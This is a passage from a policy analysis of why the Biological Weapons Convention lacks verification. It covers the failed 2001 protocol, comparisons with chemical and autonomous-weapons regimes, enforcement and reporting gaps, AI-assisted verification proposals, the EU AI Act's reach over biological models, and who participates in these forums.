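Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, answered the speech point by point. The protocol sought to list only the most relevant laboratories, and national surveys had found about 40 of those in Italy, 30 to 50 in Canada and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. The chemical treaty's list is also incomplete, since a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals need not declare itself. More broadly, they complained that Washington had judged the protocol against perfect detection instead of comparing it with the existing treaty, which offered only patchy yearly reports.

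That is a good answer to the claim that the protocol would add nothing. The surveys are less convincing about the United States, because none of those countries had a biotechnology industry of comparable size. A short list of declared facilities also leaves many undeclared ones that a cheat could use. Rosenberg's reply, in *Allergic Reaction*, was that a commercial plant is the best cover for a weapons programme, but the possibility of inspections would force the programme to move to a secret site, where it would be harder to supply and more suspicious if discovered.

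Rosenberg also blamed the United States for much of the weakness it complained about in the protocol. American negotiators had insisted on loopholes for biodefence sites, a ban on taking samples during visits and host-country control over inspectors' access. On trade secrets, she cited twelve trial visits reported by other countries, which concluded in every case that inspectors could do useful work without exposing confidential information. Most of the trials came from American allies, which weren't neutral because nearly all of them wanted a strong protocol, but the United States had reported no trials of its own.

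The objection about exports mostly concerned things that were not in the text. Rosenberg pointed out that the text's export provisions were guidelines that each state could apply as it saw fit. In *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*, Rissanen (2001) likewise noted that Mahley spent more effort on other delegations' demands than on flaws in the draft.

Most governments replied in milder terms. Australia agreed that no verification could be absolute but said the protocol would make cheating harder. Brazil, which had spoken for 35 countries from several regions three days earlier, said no treaty could be foolproof. Iran complained that the United States could have saved everyone years of work by announcing its position sooner.

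### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, thinks the talks were heading for failure regardless of what the United States did. Russia wanted to set quantities of germs below which a state would count as innocent, which would have given a small weapons programme legal cover. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on grounds of national security. In May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the older draft, which was full of unresolved alternatives.

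Some non-aligned proposals would also have been very hard for Western states to accept. One would have required a country that refused an export to defend its decision before a panel of experts, whose majority ruling would be binding. To win, the country would have needed to show that the buyer was breaking the BWC, which could have meant revealing secret intelligence. Another proposal would have cut the number of random inspections, possibly to none, in years when many countries asked for technical help.

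Ward's account clears his own delegation of blame, so it needs some caution, though he cites conference documents for most of these proposals. By July, Cuba and Iran had also become willing to discuss the compromise text. On the day of the American rejection, *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood* (Sood, 2001) expressed India's hope of concluding a protocol. Rissanen reports that some diplomats suspected certain delegations of endorsing the text to gain easy political credit, because they expected the United States to reject it. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Colin Powell, then secretary of state, said the previous administration would probably have rejected the protocol too, while the official who had coordinated that administration's policy said it would have "embraced" it. It is impossible to know whether the remaining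 objectors would have given way.

The supporters' reasons for stopping are clearer. They could have finished the text as a separate treaty among themselves but decided not to. Diplomats told Rissanen that an agreement would be meaningless without the United States, which had the world's largest biotechnology industry. They also expected China and Russia to stay out if the United States did, which would leave the protocol's supporters inspecting only one another.

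The negotiators could not even agree on a final report, because Cuba and Iran wanted it to name the United States and the United States refused. That December, on the last day of the BWC's review conference, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. No other country favoured this, Brugger reports in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*, and the chairman suspended the meeting for a year. When it resumed, members reached what Chevrier (2002), in *Waiting for Godot or Saving The Show?*, called a modest agreement. They did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022.

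### Why chemistry got inspectors

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary commercial uses, yet states created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and gave it inspectors. Dual use therefore cannot by itself explain why no international body is responsible for AI in biology.

NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, an Indian government history, says that the United States proposed intrusive inspections in 1984, and that the talks on a chemical weapons ban became more urgent when the United Nations announced that Iraq had used such weapons against Iran. The chemical industry joined the talks in 1986. According to IDSA (2012), an Indian defence research institute, the industry gave the ban its full support at a conference in Canberra in 1989. Experts also worked through difficult cases one at a time. A 1991 study, for example, dealt with how to check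 thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas.

American chemical companies accepted international inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* reports that a manufacturers' association whose members held more than 90% of the country's basic chemical capacity had backed the treaty for over a decade. The association's president acknowledged that inspectors would visit some members' plants, and he described how much its support surprised senators. The industry probably also hoped to repair a reputation that Agent Orange had damaged. The trade associations for American drug and biotechnology companies supported ratification too, so those industries did not oppose international inspection on principle.

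Treaties bind states and not companies, but this is a weaker obstacle than it seems because a state can require its companies to admit inspectors. Rosenberg adds that European drug and biotechnology firms, often branches of the same multinationals as the American ones, helped their governments prepare for the BWC protocol.

The physical difference between biological and chemical weapons is harder to dismiss. Ward points out that a few kilograms of a biological agent could cause mass casualties, that the equipment might fit in one room, and that a starter culture can grow into a dangerous quantity within days. There may therefore be no stockpile for an inspector to find. Pearson and colleagues object that Iraq also made chemical agents only when it needed them, and that toxins fall under both the biological and chemical weapons treaties. They are right that the boundary is blurred, but chemical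 agents cannot multiply as a virus can.

AI models are harder to inspect than laboratories because a downloaded copy can be on any computer. But Mahley's objection that there were too many facilities to list applies less well to models. The survey that Chan and colleagues cite covers 1,107 tools, fewer than the number of relevant facilities Mahley estimated for the United States alone. An international register of the tools would be feasible, though it could not record every copy.

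### Why a forum did not produce rules on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. Unlike AI in biology, they have had their own UN talks since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons with 128 members. The UN Secretary-General asked for a binding agreement on these weapons by the end of 2026.

The treaty's members missed that deadline at their review conference in November 2026. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but the conference agreed only to two more years of work. Anews reports that government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

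Negotiations had broad support, with 163 states backing them in a General Assembly committee the month before. But the talks run by consensus, and activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* accuse Russia and the United States, both leading developers of such weapons, of blocking stronger language. The result is consistent with that accusation. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who also chairs the current BWC working group, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

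### Which explanations survive

Slow meetings and small budgets are the weakest explanations. The protocol negotiators held 24 sessions between review conferences, and the autonomous-weapons talks also continued between theirs. The OPCW had no staff until states decided to create it, so the BWC's small budget is mostly a result of its members' choices. Slow meetings can still do damage. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports Meyer's warning that some reforms could have to wait until 2032 if the 2027 conference does not put them into effect at once.

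No existing body covers AI and biology together because treaties are divided by weapon and sector, but this doesn't explain why states haven't changed the arrangement. States have a separate forum for autonomous weapons and still haven't agreed on rules for them. The existing divisions do give opponents of a new body an argument. Mahley said in 2001 that other organisations already dealt with disease and trade, and that a new one with an overlapping mandate might get in their way.

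The chemical weapons treaty shows that a treaty can regulate private companies, but neither comparison shows whether one can control files that anyone can copy. Controlling such files is difficult, but that difficulty cannot have created the gap, because the protocol failed long before anyone could download a model that designs genomes.

The consensus rule matters, though less than its critics suggest. The Chemical Weapons Convention also came out of talks that required consensus, and there are ways around the rule. When India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. But avoiding a veto cannot make a powerful state join. The treaty has still not entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it needs, including the United States, China and India, have not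 ratified it.

Conflicting interests are the explanation that best fits all three cases. The United States secured inspections for chemical weapons, blocked them for biological weapons, and is now among the states that campaigners accuse of holding back rules on autonomous weapons. But three cases are a small sample, all concern weapons, and the chemical talks ended just after the Cold War, when relations were unusually friendly. AI in biology is mostly civilian, so governments might be more willing to compromise, or they might guard a valuable industry even more closely.

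Most of the states in the 2001 talks wanted the protocol, including European countries with large drug industries and many developing economies. South Africa submitted 78 of the roughly 450 working papers, and the United States submitted 16. The gap therefore doesn't reflect a preference shared by rich and poor states. It is closer to the truth that the United States and a few of its sharpest critics each preferred no protocol to the one the other side would have signed. The quarrel over exports continues. CBW Events reports that in August 2026 exporting countries again insisted on deciding for themselves what to sell, while importing countries wanted a way to challenge refusals.

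## What can be enforced internationally

Enforcement of the ban on biological weapons can fail in five ways. The rule may not bind a state, the state may not have to report its activities, its reports may go unchecked, those who check may lack the authority to decide that it broke the rule, or the decision may carry no penalty. A tax system deals with all five: a law sets the tax, people file returns, auditors examine some returns, the tax office or a court decides who has underpaid, and those people pay a fine. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has a binding rule and a partial system of reports. Nobody checks the reports, and the convention leaves decisions about violations and penalties to the UN Security Council.

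### Duties and reports

In practice, states carry out their duty under Article IV to prevent biological weapons at home by passing criminal laws and controlling dangerous germs. The duty is binding, but the treaty sets no deadline or minimum content for these laws, and no international official is responsible for judging whether a country's laws are good enough. Countries without such laws usually get help instead of criticism. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists several workshops held in 2025 to provide this help. Mauritania held one on its legal framework, and Comoros, which had joined the treaty that February, held one on its new obligations.

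States agreed on these reports, known as confidence-building measures, in 1986. Governments are supposed to submit forms every April about the previous year. The forms cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, the publication of research, national laws, past weapons work and vaccine plants. None covers AI models or the computer design of organisms. According to a briefing to delegates published by the United Nations, the forms have not changed since 2011.

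More states now file these reports than ever before. CBW Events (2025) counts 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024, when about 60% of members filed. By 12 September 2025 the support unit had received another 108, from 57% of a slightly larger membership, and it expected the year's total to pass the record. Far fewer states report on their compliance at the five-yearly review conferences. Of the nineteen parties in the Middle East, only Qatar and Saudi Arabia submitted a compliance report in 2022.

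Even a full set of returns would not amount to verification, because the support unit collects the forms but does not check whether they are true. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, list other problems, including low participation, doubts about accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access to many of the returns. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) reports that delegates discussed these problems in August 2025 but could not agree whether filing is voluntary or whether a political promise to file carries some obligation. Several wanted to end the argument by making returns compulsory. Bhutan said the main obstacle for small states was a lack of resources, not of political will.

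If Bhutan is right, a missing return is poor evidence that a state is hiding something. A completed return is not much better evidence that a state is innocent, because the Soviet Union filed returns in the late 1980s while running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### How a state can complain

A state that suspects another of cheating has three formal options. Under Article V it can consult the other state directly or ask for a meeting of all the parties. Under Article VI it can take a complaint, with its evidence, to the Security Council. The parties have promised to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but the Council does not have to start one.

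The remaining route is outside the treaty. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, under a mechanism that the General Assembly set up in 1987 and the Security Council endorsed in 1988. No vote is needed, so no country can veto a mission. The Secretary-General has no standing team of inspectors and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance. The mechanism is seriously limited because it applies only to alleged use, which leaves out secret laboratories and stockpiles, and because the experts need permission to enter the country concerned.

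The Secretary-General has never sent a mission to investigate a biological attack. The best-known mission went to Syria in 2013 to investigate the alleged use of chemical weapons. It confirmed that someone had used the nerve agent sarin on civilians near Damascus, but its mandate did not allow it to say who. Of the five parts of enforcement, the mission could verify an attack but could not make a finding against a state.

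States have held only two formal meetings under Article V. One followed Cuba's 1997 allegation that an American aircraft had released crop-eating insects over Cuban territory. The United States denied it, and the British diplomat who chaired the meeting reported that the case was too technically complex, and too much time had passed, to reach a definite conclusion.

### Russia's complaint of 2022

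The second case went further. In March 2022, within weeks of invading Ukraine, Russia alleged that the United States was funding military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories worked on public health, and that American money had paid to make them safer and to secure dangerous germs left over from Soviet times. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025), a commentary for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, refers to years of Russian disinformation about these laboratories.

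Months later Russia used the treaty's own procedures, first asking for a meeting under Article V. The meeting took place in Geneva that September and ended without an agreed conclusion. In October Russia filed a complaint with the Security Council, the first by any state under Article VI, and attached some 300 pages of material. Its draft resolution would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate and report back within weeks.

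The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it. The vote is therefore not an example of the veto blocking an inquiry. Russia failed to win over even Brazil, India, Kenya and Mexico, which are not reliable allies of the United States.

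Nobody impartial had checked Russia's claim, though the procedure arguably worked in that a state with a weak case got a hearing and lost. The UN's disarmament chief told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. The proposed commission would not have been impartial either, because the accuser and the accused would both have sat on it. Russia could therefore go on making the accusation. CBW Events reports that in August 2026 Russia was still pressing the BWC's working group to consider its proposal for reports on military laboratories abroad.

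Even a strong case might fail if the accused state were a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The United States has said in its public arms control reports for several years that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies. The United States has not taken this accusation to the Council under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, and if it did, Russia could veto any investigation.

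The BWC itself contains no penalties. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force under its general powers, and individual countries can apply their own sanctions. The chemical weapons treaty gives its members somewhat more power to penalise violations. In April 2021 they voted to suspend Syria's voting rights, after OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. The decision needed a two-thirds majority, and no country could veto it. But the penalty was mild, and it came nearly eight years after the sarin attack near Damascus.

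### Staff and money

The BWC Implementation Support Unit has four posts, including one that the members added in 2022. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officials of the unit and an intern as that meeting's secretariat. The unit organises meetings, collects the yearly returns, and helps countries join the treaty and carry it out. According to UN News, the unit's head, Daniel Feakes, compared it in 2018 with the OPCW, which then had about 500 staff and its own facilities for training inspectors.

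Their budgets differ just as much. The BWC's budget for 2017 was $1.1 million, according to the BWPP, a network of organisations that monitors the treaty. The OPCW spends roughly €80 million a year. The BWC's costs have risen since 2017 because its members have added meetings, but the extra money pays for conference rooms and interpreters, not inspections.

These figures overstate how neglected the BWC is. For its first 25 years, until 2023, the OPCW had to watch governments destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. No BWC member admits to having a biological stockpile, so an inspectorate would not need staff for that. It would still need inspectors for laboratories and vaccine plants, and the BWC has none. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, told delegates in 2025 that there was a "complete imbalance" between the risk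 and the resources.

Members set the budget by consensus, and another report by CBW Events (2025) notes that many delegations were struggling to get their governments to accept higher contributions. Even holding the yearly meeting that oversees the budget has become difficult. In December 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva for a three-day meeting that closed on the first afternoon. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) attributes the early close to procedural objections that Russia had also raised in the two previous years. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia's position.

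### Why biology is hard to check, and models harder

The basic method of nuclear inspection is to weigh a country's uranium and compare the total with the records. This method is of little use in biology because bacteria and viruses, unlike uranium, multiply. Someone can take a trace from a laboratory freezer without changing the inventory, grow more elsewhere, and destroy it before an inspector arrives.

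Dual use causes a different difficulty, because a visitor cannot immediately tell a legitimate project from a covert one. Fluegel reports that some BWC specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible for this reason. Inspectors probably cannot prove that a laboratory is innocent, but they can look for signs that fit a weapons programme better than a medical one, such as military guards at a plant that has no products to sell. A treaty that bans things according to their purpose needs this kind of indirect evidence, because inspectors cannot observe purpose directly.

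AI models make these problems worse because they can be copied to any computer and their purpose can change quickly. Chan and colleagues describe a drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that setting to favor toxicity, the model listed tens of thousands of candidate poisons within hours. An inspection the day before would have found an ordinary research tool.

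The same problem applies to models whose developers have taken precautions. An inspector could have confirmed that Evo 2's training data left out viruses that infect people. But a separate copy of the model was later retrained on 110 such viruses, according to Chan and colleagues, and nobody could have detected this by examining the original files.

A list of models would also go out of date quickly. In the survey of biological tools that Chan and colleagues cite, developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Large general-purpose models are easier to monitor because training them takes huge data centres that only a few companies can afford. Biological models are much smaller, and university groups have built some of the leading ones. International checks are therefore more likely to succeed once the work moves beyond the computer, at the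 DNA supplier or the laboratory.

### Experiments in verification

The BWC's members have not tried to negotiate an inspection system since the protocol talks halted in 2001, but researchers have kept testing verification methods. UNIDIR describes a study in which King's College London and VERTIC, a British non-profit that specialises in verifying treaties, borrowed a technique called acquisition path analysis from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's analysts work out every plausible route a country could take to obtain material for a nuclear weapon, then decide which points on those routes most need monitoring.

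The British team did the same for hypothetical biological weapons programmes. They traced each route from obtaining an agent to turning it into a weapon, and at each stage they listed "observables", the signs an outsider might detect. They then asked which monitoring measures would detect them. When they compared the scenarios with the BWC's existing yearly reports, they found important practical gaps that the reports did not capture in every case.

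This result is useful because governments have argued for decades about whether verification works, and a method like this could show specifically which measure detects which activity, at what cost and with how much intrusion. It does not show that any measure would catch a real programme. Every route to a nuclear weapon requires one of a few rare materials, but biological weapons have no equivalent bottleneck, and a cheat may choose a route that the analysts did not consider.

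VERIBIO, a project at two universities in Hamburg, is working on the narrower problem of how to monitor an industrial plant without learning its secrets. The researchers use an AI model that recognises the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in production. If the fingerprint deviates from normal, someone may have replaced the strain with one that makes a harmful agent. In principle, an inspector would see only an alarm, so the company could keep the details of its process confidential.

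That would partly answer the objection about trade secrets that American negotiators raised in 2001. But the research is at an early stage, and the method's usefulness will depend on how often it raises false alarms, since companies also change their strains for good commercial reasons. It also works only in plants that agree to be monitored, and a secret site would not agree.

Another proposal, from Cassidy Nelson in UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations*, is for BWC members to hold a digital verification exercise that would not require site visits. Earlier trials have mostly been mock inspections. In this one, the organisers would simulate a violation, and participants would try to detect it by using AI to search public information and trade records. The exercise would be cheap, and countries without large intelligence services could take part.

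The main weakness of such searches is false alarms. Suppose that a country has 10,000 legitimate biological facilities and one illegal one, and that an AI system flags 99% of illegal facilities and 1% of legitimate ones. It will probably find the illegal facility, but it will also flag about 100 legitimate ones. AI could therefore narrow the search considerably, but inspectors would still have to visit about 100 sites to find out which alarm was real. These numbers are invented, although 10,000 is within the range that the American negotiator gave for his own country in 2001.

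### The American proposal

AI-based verification received its most prominent support on 23 September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the protocol. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, adds that American diplomats encouraged other countries at the General Assembly's disarmament committee to join the initiative.

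Few details followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, notes that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. That December, the United States held a lunchtime event in Geneva instead of submitting a paper on the idea to the BWC's working group. At the event, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could improve the yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and strengthen checks on DNA orders. He turned to verification only in his last paragraph, and did not connect it to AI there. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how AI-assisted verification could keep people's confidence, the officials avoided the question.

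The Trench concludes that the speech never had a concrete idea behind it. Fluegel accepts that the technical content was thin but thinks the political signal was valuable. He suggested that other members press the United States to act on its interest, for example by inviting it to supply American AI tools to help poorer countries complete their reports. Ten weeks after the speech, he wrote that nothing further had happened and the opportunity was fading.

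The positions American diplomats have taken since then are better evidence than the speech. In February 2026, members discussed what a future group on verification should examine. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States wanted the future group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require the destruction of existing ones. Many delegations objected, and some wanted verification to cover Article X, on the exchange of technology, which would mean checking whether rich countries share their equipment as well as whether anyone is making weapons. In August the United States questioned wording about measures being legally binding.

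The narrower scope is defensible, since inspectors have enough to do without judging export licences. The reluctance about binding rules is harder to reconcile with a promise to enforce the treaty. Some delegations argue that no effective verification system can be voluntary, while others would combine a binding core with voluntary additions. A purely voluntary AI tool would improve reporting, but a state with something to hide could decline to use it. Another question is who would build the system and choose its data. In August, India asked for any verification arrangements to apply equally to all members, and a system designed and run by one country would have trouble meeting that condition.

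### What national law can do

Governments have far more power over companies than international bodies have over governments. The clearest example for AI is the European Union's AI Act. Its duties for companies that provide general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The law also applies to companies based outside the EU if they offer their models there.

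For the most advanced general-purpose models, the Act provides all five parts of enforcement. Developers must by law assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk that a model helps someone with biological weapons, and they must report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. It can decide that a company has broken the law, and the company can challenge that decision in court. The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

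These powers probably do not extend to most specialised biological models. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the rough test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a model must have taken more than 10²³ calculations to train and must be able to generate language, or images or video from text.

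The largest version of Evo 2, the genome model behind the bacteriophage designs, has about 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and Chan and colleagues put its training data at about nine trillion DNA letters. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, a common way to estimate training computation, gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, about twenty times the threshold. But Evo 2 produces DNA sequences, not language, so it fails the other condition. The guidelines also exclude models built only to play chess or simulate the weather, however much computing they used.

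The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. It is debatable whether a model that anyone can download qualifies. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the law, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree. But under the current interpretation, the Commission can act against a company whose chatbot helps with biological weapons but cannot stop a university from releasing a genome model.

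The boundary is awkward because general-purpose models and biological design tools increasingly work together. If a general-purpose model operates a design tool, the Commission can require the model's developer to address the risk, but not the tool's developer. A company that built one model for both conversation and genomes would probably come under the Act. That could give developers a small incentive to keep biological models separate, since those carry lighter duties.

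### Whether the ban has held without inspectors

CBW Events, which has followed the BWC for two decades, offers a reasonable reply to much of this criticism. It accepts that the treaty lacks an institution and formal verification, but argues that biological weapons did not spread as many commentators feared, and that the treaty had a major part in this. Feakes told UN News in 2018 that no state says it needs biological weapons. During the treaty's half-century, by contrast, several countries openly built nuclear weapons, and some defended their right to them.

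Inspection is evidently not the main thing that decides whether a government uses a banned weapon. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and accepted inspectors, but went on using chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, yet no government has carried out a comparable series of biological attacks since it took effect.

Countries have rarely used biological weapons, but they can violate the treaty just by making them. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three founding sponsors, and it greatly expanded its weapons programme after joining. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States asked for an explanation under the treaty, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The treaty's procedures had failed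 to expose the largest known violation, and no penalty followed. Defenders of the BWC can fairly say that the ban at least forced the programme into hiding. Other programmes may have stayed hidden, which would make the treaty's record worse than it looks.

It is also unclear how much of the restraint is due to the treaty. Lewis argues that biological weapons are unpredictable and hard to use, which would explain why armies have avoided them, with or without a ban. Both causes have probably contributed, but their effects can't be separated because no one can observe what would have happened over the last fifty years without the BWC.

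Enforcement has the weakest record against individuals. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax in the United States and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory, though a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from a legal and well-known institution, and an international inspector who visited every few years would probably not have noticed anything wrong. National controls on staff and materials had a better chance of preventing the attack but also failed.

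Past restraint is also a less reliable guide if AI makes biological weapons easier to develop. The trials so far have neither shown nor ruled out that it does. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and still stayed secret for nearly twenty years. A few people with a computer can adapt a downloaded biological model, although they would need a laboratory to make anything from its designs.

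## Who takes part, and how participation is measured

A country can take part in these forums in at least six ways: it can join a treaty, attend the meetings, speak at them, supply scientific experts, set the agenda or draft the text, and contribute money. People who say that developing economies participate too little rarely explain which of these they are counting, yet a country that is weak on one may be strong on another. Niger had no delegation at the yearly meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in December 2025. Eight months later, at a negotiating session, it decided where one day's work would begin and proposed wording on scientific advisers that only the United States opposed.

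### Joining and attending

Measured by membership, almost all developing economies take part in the BWC. The most recent states to join were Comoros and Kiribati, both in 2025 (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2025). The eight UN members that have not joined are Israel and seven developing economies (Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Haiti, Somalia and Syria). Four of the eight have signed the convention but not ratified it.

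Attendance is much lower than membership. The report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties in December 2025 lists 119 delegations, or 63% of the members. Roughly 70 of them came from countries that the World Bank classes as low or middle income, so developing economies were a majority of those attending, but many others were absent. In the UN's Eastern European group, 22 of 23 members attended, as did 23 of 28 in the Western group, which includes the United States. Only about half attended from each of the other three groups: 30 of 53 from Asia and the Pacific, 26 of 49 from Africa, and 16 of 32 from Latin America and the Caribbean. The absent members included the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Vietnam and Tanzania, which have a combined population of about 280 million.

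This was one short meeting, so the pattern may differ at others. Income does not fully explain who was absent, since the five Western absentees were Andorra, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Monaco and New Zealand. Four of these are tiny, which suggests that the size of a country's foreign ministry also matters.

A similar share of BWC members, just under 60%, file the treaty's yearly reports. A ministry can file a report without sending anyone to Geneva, so travel costs can't be the only obstacle. Some governments struggle to collect the information. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) describes a step-by-step approach, promoted by Japan, that lets a government begin with only the forms it can complete.

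The Australia Group of exporting countries is far narrower, with 42 member countries plus the European Union. Only five of the 42 are low- or middle-income by the World Bank's 2025 list: Argentina, India, Mexico, Türkiye and Ukraine. No African country belongs. Most of the countries that have to buy the controlled goods abroad therefore have no say in the group's control lists. Poorer countries can join, as India did in 2018, but only if they produce or export such goods and run their own export controls.

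### The AI forums

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI produced the best-known figure on participation in AI governance in 2024. It examined seven international initiatives from outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the declarations of the first two AI summits. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of them, and only seven countries were party to all.

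That contrast came partly from the choice of initiatives. One of the seven was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no country outside the G7 could have taken part in all of them. The sample also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which has almost universal support. The choice of initiatives is a weaker explanation for the figure of 118, because several of them were open to more countries than joined.

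Participation in the summits has since broadened. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, ended with a declaration by the European Union and 28 countries, ten of them low- or middle-income. In February 2026 India became the first developing economy to host a summit, and about 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration in New Delhi. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is broader still, since the UN describes it as open to every member state. But endorsing a summit declaration commits a government to very little, because the text is not binding.

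It is also hard to tell from an attendance list why a country is missing. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by Podar, Baffour and other youth advocates for the 2025 Paris summit, suggests three possible reasons: the hosts may not have invited the country, it may have lacked the staff and money to contribute, or the agenda may not have covered its concerns. Only the first is exclusion in the ordinary sense, and it can't explain a member's absence from BWC meetings, which are open to all members. Podar and colleagues don't try to establish which reason applies to which country.

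The network of government AI institutes remains small, and Kenya is the only developing economy among its founders. Kenya's membership shows that the founders did not set out to exclude poorer countries. But most governments have no institute that could test an advanced model, so they have little to contribute to the network's testing.

### Counting seats on the UN panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI has the most varied membership of the expert bodies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued an open call for candidates, and his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* reports that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by two UN agencies and the UN's technology office. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* says that the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointments.

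IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists the 37 countries that the panel's 40 members come from. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Seventeen members, or about 43%, come from countries that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, although those countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people.

A simple way to judge such a list is to divide a region's share of the seats by its share of something else, such as UN member states or world population. A result of 1 means the two shares match, and a result below 1 means the region is underrepresented. Africa has 8 of the 40 seats (20%) and 54 of the UN's 193 member states (28%), which gives 0.7, so it is underrepresented by that measure. But it has about 19% of the world's population, which gives slightly more than 1, so by population it has its fair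 share.

| UN regional group | Seats | Member states | People (billions) | Ratio by states | Ratio by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 54 | 1.55 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 23 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 33 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Western Europe and others, with the United States | 15 | 29 | 0.95 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

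The Western group has far more than its share of seats on both measures, but which regions are most underrepresented depends on the measure. By number of states, the Asia-Pacific region comes closest to its share, while Latin America and Eastern Europe do worst. By population, the Asia-Pacific region is the only one with too few seats, and it has less than half of its share. Almost any region outside the West can therefore cite one of these measures to argue that it is underrepresented.

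Each denominator gives odd results. Counting by states treats India and Saint Kitts and Nevis as equally represented because each has one member on the panel, although India has more than a sixth of the world's people and Saint Kitts and Nevis has fewer than 50,000. Allocating seats by population would give India and China about 14 of the 40 between them, and most small countries would never get one. The panel is also small enough that a single appointment can change the ratios noticeably. One more African member would raise Africa's ratio by states from 0.7 to 0.8.

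The way countries are grouped affects measured participation as much as the choice of denominator does. Podar and colleagues put the Global South at 88% of the world's population, which would make its shortage of seats look worse. But there is no agreed list of Global South countries, and the signatories who speak for the Global South in their report include a group from Saudi Arabia, a high-income country.

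A region's number of states and its population are both poor guides to how many people there could do the work. A test for bias in the selection would compare each region's share of seats with its share of qualified candidates, which would require a breakdown of the 2,600 applications by country. Even that would miss people who never applied because their universities lacked the computing power for the research. Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. A scientist born in Lagos who has spent a career in California may know American laboratories better than Nigerian ones.

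### Speaking and drafting

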